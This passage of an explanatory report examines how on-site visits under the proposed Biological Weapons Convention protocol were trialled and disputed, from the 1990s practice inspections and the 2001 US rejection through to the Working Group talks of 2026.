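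Pugwash, an organisation that brings scientists and officials together for private discussions, had held the 1991 workshop on the chemical trials in Geneva. A Pugwash group met there again in November 1998, three months after the Austrian trial, to discuss the unresolved parts of the biological protocol. Its 33 participants spent much of their time on random visits, which were then the most disputed type. Feakes, who wrote the report of the meeting, describes the arguments about deterrence and the drug industry's objections but mentions no results from practice visits. The participants came from thirteen countries, none of them Canada, Australia, Austria or a Nordic state.

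Mathews wanted as many member states as possible to run a practice visit and report on it. He also wanted governments worried about sensitive sites to rehearse investigations there, as the British had done at nuclear weapons facilities for the chemical treaty. He suggested that states survey their industries to find out which of the draft declaration rules identified the relevant plants. Britain had submitted a survey of its microbiological facilities in 1996, but few other states had done anything similar. Mathews hoped that the negotiators would finish by the end of 2000, which left little time for this work. The chemical treaty's negotiators had begun similar work about four years before they finished.

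The few governments that had worked closely with their biotechnology companies gave Mathews the impression that the industry was supportive once it understood the proposals, and that this support extended to some form of random visit. He reported that staff of biotechnology and drug companies who had taken part in a practice visit compared it with the frequent inspections they already received from medicines regulators and from safety and environmental agencies. They said an occasional and relatively non-intrusive visit under the protocol would not be a problem by comparison.

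PhRMA, the association of American drug companies, opposed non-challenge visits, and its European counterpart, EFPIA, shared its negative view of random ones. According to Feakes, both would accept only voluntary "familiarisation" visits, which could educate inspectors but must not try to resolve questions about declarations. He added that not all companies agreed with the associations.

Experience may explain part of this difference, since the staff whom Mathews cited had seen a visit and many of the associations' members had not. But companies that agree to host a trial are probably already more relaxed about visits, and Mathews did not say how many people made the comment or which companies they worked for. The staff's comparison is more convincing about disruption than about secrecy. A drug company opens its records to a medicines regulator because it needs the regulator's approval to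 sell its products, and national law requires the regulator to protect what it learns. A visitor under the protocol would have no such approval to give and might come from a country where a competitor is based.

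## The dispute over what visits could detect and expose

In the spring of 2001 Tibor Tóth, who chaired the Ad Hoc Group, gave the negotiators a compromise text to replace their heavily bracketed draft. It provided for random visits, called transparency visits, as well as visits to clarify declarations and investigations of suspected violations. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that more than fifty of the roughly 55 states taking part supported the text as the basis for an agreement when the group met in July. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text even with changes.

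### The American objection

In his speech, which USINFO published in full as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley said that the protocol "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance", would do little to deter governments that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Most of his argument concerned declarations and visits, but he had other complaints, chiefly about attempts to weaken export controls.

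Mahley first said that the United States alone had thousands of facilities relevant to the BWC, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. States would declare only some of their relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, which he called "twice-removed randomness". He also expected most visits to take place in the countries least likely to be building weapons, because those countries had most of the world's biological industry. Stronger inspection powers would not have satisfied him, because American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide useful, accurate or complete information.

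Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had explained the reasoning two weeks earlier at a congressional hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). He said that a chemical arsenal requires many tons of agent, but a comparable biological one requires only pounds, and the equipment fits into a small space in an ordinary building. A government could clean up before a visit or avoid the risk by working at an undeclared site. In his view, only national intelligence, especially from people with direct knowledge of a programme, could uncover a violation.

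The protocol's supporters replied that the United States was judging it by the wrong standard. Barbara Rosenberg, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons, accepted that no protocol could detect violations with high confidence (Rosenberg, in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*). The protocol's aim was to make cheating riskier and to give honest states a way to answer accusations. She added that many of the text's weaknesses were concessions to the United States. For example, all visits required at least two weeks' notice, and the host controlled what visitors could do on site.

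Pearson and colleagues also complained that the United States had submitted only 16 of the more than 450 working papers in the negotiations. Two of the 16 proposed wording for clarification visits, and they saw little sign in these papers that the US government rejected the whole approach. But Lacey testified that three administrations had consistently held that a protocol could not make the BWC verifiable, and that the previous administration had sought greater transparency instead. American proposals for visits are compatible with that position. Washington's new conclusion in July 2001 was that the transparency was not worth the risk either.

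### The American mock inspections

The United States had also run its own mock inspections from 1994 to 1996. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories and a member of the American delegation until 1999, described them in *An Impractical Protocol*. The teams went to vaccine production facilities, university and medical school laboratories, and biodefence sites. The organisers chose inspectors who did not know the site or its staff, and tried scenarios ranging from checking a declaration to investigating an alleged use of biological weapons.

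Zelicoff reported that visits to check declarations or build confidence "failed miserably". The inspectors left less confident that a legal facility was complying with the treaty than when they arrived. Only investigations of a specific allegation of use were robust enough to confirm or rule out a violation.

He gave three reasons for the failure. Legitimate vaccine and drug production looks like weapons production until the final step of filling the weapon. Even small laboratories rarely keep a central record of their microbes and toxins, so their declarations contain mistakes that look like concealment. And laboratories differ widely in how they handle, store and dispose of microbes, so it is hard for a visitor to tell what is normal.

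Suppose a university department declares twelve dangerous strains and the visitors find fifteen. The extra three belonged to a researcher who moved away and left them in a freezer. Zelicoff's inspectors might find this suspicious. Britain and Brazil, after their visit to the Butantan institute, would have considered it a mistake that the visit had allowed the department to correct. The team's conclusion would depend on whether it had time to trace the strains and whether it believed the explanation.

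At the 2001 hearing, Mahley said the government had run no official trials at American drug companies. The companies were wary because publishing the results would have given one company's information to its competitors. Mahley confirmed that activities at government sites had produced some of the ambiguities that worried Washington. The vaccine plants that Zelicoff mentioned without naming may therefore have been publicly owned.

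*U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021), a later government account, describes one such exercise, the National Trial Visit, at a government-owned site that had to give access while protecting confidential business information. It reports that it was "almost impossible" to demonstrate that illegal work was not taking place there, had not taken place and would not take place in future. No inspection could demonstrate the last of these. More damaging to the case for visits, where the site refused access, the visitors became more concerned about what was happening there, even though the hosts had offered other ways to answer their questions.

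This contradicts the results of the British practice inspections, in which teams could usually get what they needed indirectly. The difference may come from the sites, the inspectors' experience or how much the hosts were willing to show, but the published accounts are not detailed enough to tell. Zelicoff did not say how many inspections took place or how the organisers measured confidence, and the British summary was no more precise. Each government also reported results that supported its own position in the negotiations.

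Zelicoff wrote that most American agencies wanted to share the results, but that a single official at the National Security Council withheld them until late in the talks. Congress then sought better evidence through a 1999 law requiring a thorough experimental assessment of what on-site inspections could do for the BWC. CSIS reported five years later that the executive branch had not carried it out.

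### The chance of catching a violator

The European Union had conceded in 1996 that a non-challenge visit was unlikely to find concrete evidence, but it argued that inspectors might notice inconsistencies. It thought this risk would help deter governments from cheating.

The trials could test only part of this argument. Visits to innocent sites, such as the four British inspections, can show how much they burden the host and how often legitimate work raises false alarms, but not how often a team would catch a cheat.

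To measure how often visits would detect a violation or raise a false alarm, the organisers would have had to stage violations. For example, they could have chosen ten plants and had the managers of five run undeclared batches of a harmless microbe and falsify the logs. If inspectors who did not know which five these were had raised the alarm at two of them and at one of the other five, the organisers would have had rough estimates of 40% for detection and 20% for false alarms. Neither Zelicoff nor Brown describes a staged violation, and the published British, Canadian and Australian findings mention none. Zelicoff's claim that an investigation of alleged use could confirm a violation would also have needed such a test.

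Without a measured detection rate, one can only calculate with assumed ones. The coordinator's 1999 proposal would have meant about 93 random visits a year. Assume that states declare 1,000 sites and that each is equally likely to be drawn every year. A given site then has a 9.3% chance of a visit in any year and about a 39% chance of at least one in five years. Assume also that a team visiting a site where cheating is going on notices it one time in ten. The chance of detection over five years is then:

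1 − (1 − 0.093 × 0.1)⁵ ≈ 4.6%

The 1,000 sites and the one-in-ten rate are illustrative assumptions. If teams noticed cheating half the time, the chance of detecting a violation would be about 21%, and if they always noticed it, the chance would still be no more than 39%. According to Zelicoff, the American standard for verification was at least a 50% chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. Random visits at this rate would fall short of that standard over five years, however good the inspectors were.

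False alarms make the results harder to use. Suppose that one of the 1,000 sites is cheating and that visitors suspect one in twenty of the innocent sites they visit. The inspectorate would have nearly five false alarms a year, but at the one-in-ten rate it would catch the violator about once a century. It would need a quick and discreet way to clear innocent sites, or governments would soon stop taking its suspicions seriously. This supports Zelicoff's concern about ambiguity, but it also strengthens the case for the clarification visits that the drug industry opposed.

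Whether 4.6% is the substantial risk of discovery that Australia claimed for routine inspections depends on what the cheating government stands to lose. James Leonard, a retired ambassador who had helped negotiate the BWC, told the House Committee on Government Reform that violators would worry about a botched clean-up or a defector and would tend to overestimate what the United States could discover. But he also thought such a government would probably refuse to join the protocol, in which case inspectors would not visit it.

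Random visits would not cover undeclared sites. The best reply to this objection came from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, whose argument Rosenberg summarised. Without visits, a government would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate plant, where fermenters and deliveries of nutrient broth attract no attention. Random visits would make that cover less safe and might push the programme to a secret site. There the government would have to hide all the equipment it should have declared, because merely having it undeclared would be a violation. If a satellite or an informant revealed the site, other states could ask for an investigation.

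MacEachin's argument applies only to equipment that the rules require a state to declare. Lacey pointed out that it would be impractical to declare every brewery, yogurt maker and academic laboratory, although many of them could be used illegally. A government that used a brewery exempt from declaration would keep a legitimate cover and face no random visits. The protocol would have made only some of the best hiding places riskier to use, so its value as a deterrent depended heavily on which sites states had to declare. The trials could not settle this, because the organisers chose the sites themselves.

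### What inspectors found in Iraq

Both sides cited the United Nations inspections of Iraq. The inspection body, UNSCOM, could arrive anywhere in the country without notice and demand any document, yet Iraq denied for more than four years that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspections led it to admit the programme on 1 July 1995 (Yang (2014)).

One discrepancy was of the kind the EU had described. Inspectors found that Iraq had large quantities of material for growing microbes and asked what it was for. According to Leonard, Iraqi officials answered that someone had mistakenly added a zero to the purchase order, so ten times too much had arrived. An inspector who has only toured a plant cannot test such an answer. UNSCOM could go back, ask for more records and compare them with earlier statements, much as the Canadian team had cross-checked its data on a single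 visit.

Zelicoff drew the opposite lesson from UNSCOM's work. He wrote that each of its executive directors had lamented its failure to reveal the full extent of Iraq's programme, despite powers unprecedented in arms control. He saw little hope that visitors who came with the host's permission would succeed where inspectors with unlimited access had failed.

Iraq shows that inspectors can expose a false declaration by comparing records over several years, even when a government is determined to deceive them. This is much better evidence for repeated investigations of a suspected state than for random visits under Tóth's text. UNSCOM knew which country to suspect, whereas a team on a random visit would have gone to a site drawn by lot, given two weeks' notice, accepted the host's limits on access and probably not returned for years.

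### Company secrets and biodefence

Brown quotes the heads of three American associations, for drug companies, biotechnology firms and makers of animal medicines, who wrote that clarification visits were really "low-threshold challenge inspections". They expected such visits to endanger research and disrupt business while doing little for the treaty. Supporters had designed the visits to avoid accusations, but the associations had a point, because Tóth's text allowed the organisation's Executive Council to make a clarification visit compulsory. The public might see a compulsory visit about biological weapons as an accusation.

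Supporters could cite the protocol's text in response to concerns about secrecy. It prohibited sampling during non-challenge visits, so visitors could not leave with a company's production strain, and it let the host decide what they saw. Mahley confirmed both points at the hearing. Rosenberg argued that companies would have more protection than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already ratified and which covered many of the same facilities. She also wrote that the text exempted drug plants from visits unless they made licensed vaccines. Mahley doubted this and said that any declared production facility could receive a visit.

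In his July speech, Mahley argued that the safeguards were still inadequate because visitors could infer secrets from what they saw. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment may explain why it is more efficient than a rival's. British officials had noticed a similar danger in their own trials. Mahley added that a host who used the safeguards freely might look guilty, and that a competitor or hostile government could exploit the suspicion. The visitors' reaction to closed areas in the National Trial Visit lends some support to this fear.

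Experience with real chemical inspections was more reassuring. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (2000), Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the first seven American companies to be inspected. Company officials believed they had protected their secrets and still satisfied the inspectors. One firm moved barrels of unrelated chemicals to a room the inspectors would not enter. Another covered the labels on its pipes, and a third put harmless information on its control-room screens. None reported bad publicity. The companies put their costs at between $6,000 and $107,000, though they included different items and Brock's office could not audit the figures.

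Brock warned against applying these results directly to biology, since the negotiators had not yet settled the protocol's rules. The first inspection had taken place only four months before he testified, too soon for a leaked secret to appear in a competitor's product, so his findings are better evidence about disruption and publicity than about lasting commercial harm.

The risk to biodefence was different because it came from the declarations and would exist even without visits. Mahley explained that if one declaration identified a defence laboratory and another listed the agents it worked with, an enemy could work out which diseases the United States was preparing for and choose something else. He nevertheless told the hearing that biodefence sites should not be exempt as a category, because if they were, nobody would believe that the United States was being transparent.

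Not every government took commercial secrecy seriously. Mahley complained that in the week of the rejection, one delegation had asked to delete every reference to confidential proprietary information because, it said, the issue concerned only a few advanced countries. American companies could reasonably wonder how well an organisation with such members would protect their information.

### Trials and visits since 2001

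In 2004, fourteen scientists and managers with experience in the American drug and biotechnology industries planned the missing experiments. Two of them had inspected biological sites in Iraq. Their plan, which CSIS published, would start with a simple trial to test whether the method worked at all, then move to more complex and demanding ones as inspectors and companies gained experience. Before each visit, the inspectors would study public information about the site and adjust their tactics.

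In some ways these experts wanted more access than Tóth's text had allowed. Inspectors would examine the company's strain collection and automatically take a sample of the final product. Companies could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty. The experts considered sampling the strongest tool, apart from documents, for exposing a violation, so the negotiators had protected companies but made violations harder to detect by prohibiting it in non-challenge visits. The experts spoke for themselves, not their employers, but their plan shows that some people who knew the industry's secrets well thought five days of inspection need not expose them.

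Governments have continued to hold voluntary visits without a protocol. Germany hosted one for other member states in 2016. A host that chooses the site and the date can show visitors how the site works and answer their questions, but it faces none of the uncertainty that random selection was meant to create.

Verification returned to the formal agenda in 2022, when the member states set up a Working Group to strengthen the BWC. According to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024), China, Iran and Russia wanted to return to a single binding treaty like the protocol, while the United States, Britain and the EU preferred separate, smaller steps. In November 2024 the United States and six other states proposed an organisation whose tasks would include familiarisation visits to maximum-containment laboratories. The drug industry had been willing to accept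 voluntary visits of that name in the 1990s. The proposal would leave out ordinary vaccine and fermentation plants, where most of the trials had taken place, and would have little effect in the many countries that have no maximum-containment laboratory.

In 2026 the Working Group's ninth session ended with much of its report agreed but no final deal. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, the chair estimated that 93.5% of the text was marked green, for agreed wording, or yellow. The disputes that afternoon concerned peaceful cooperation, decisions by consensus and the membership of advisory bodies. Italy's ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, said that a possible agreement was taking shape mainly on two new mechanisms, for scientific advice and international cooperation. He warned that the whole process might collapse if the member states failed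 to agree in the one week of negotiations left, in December.
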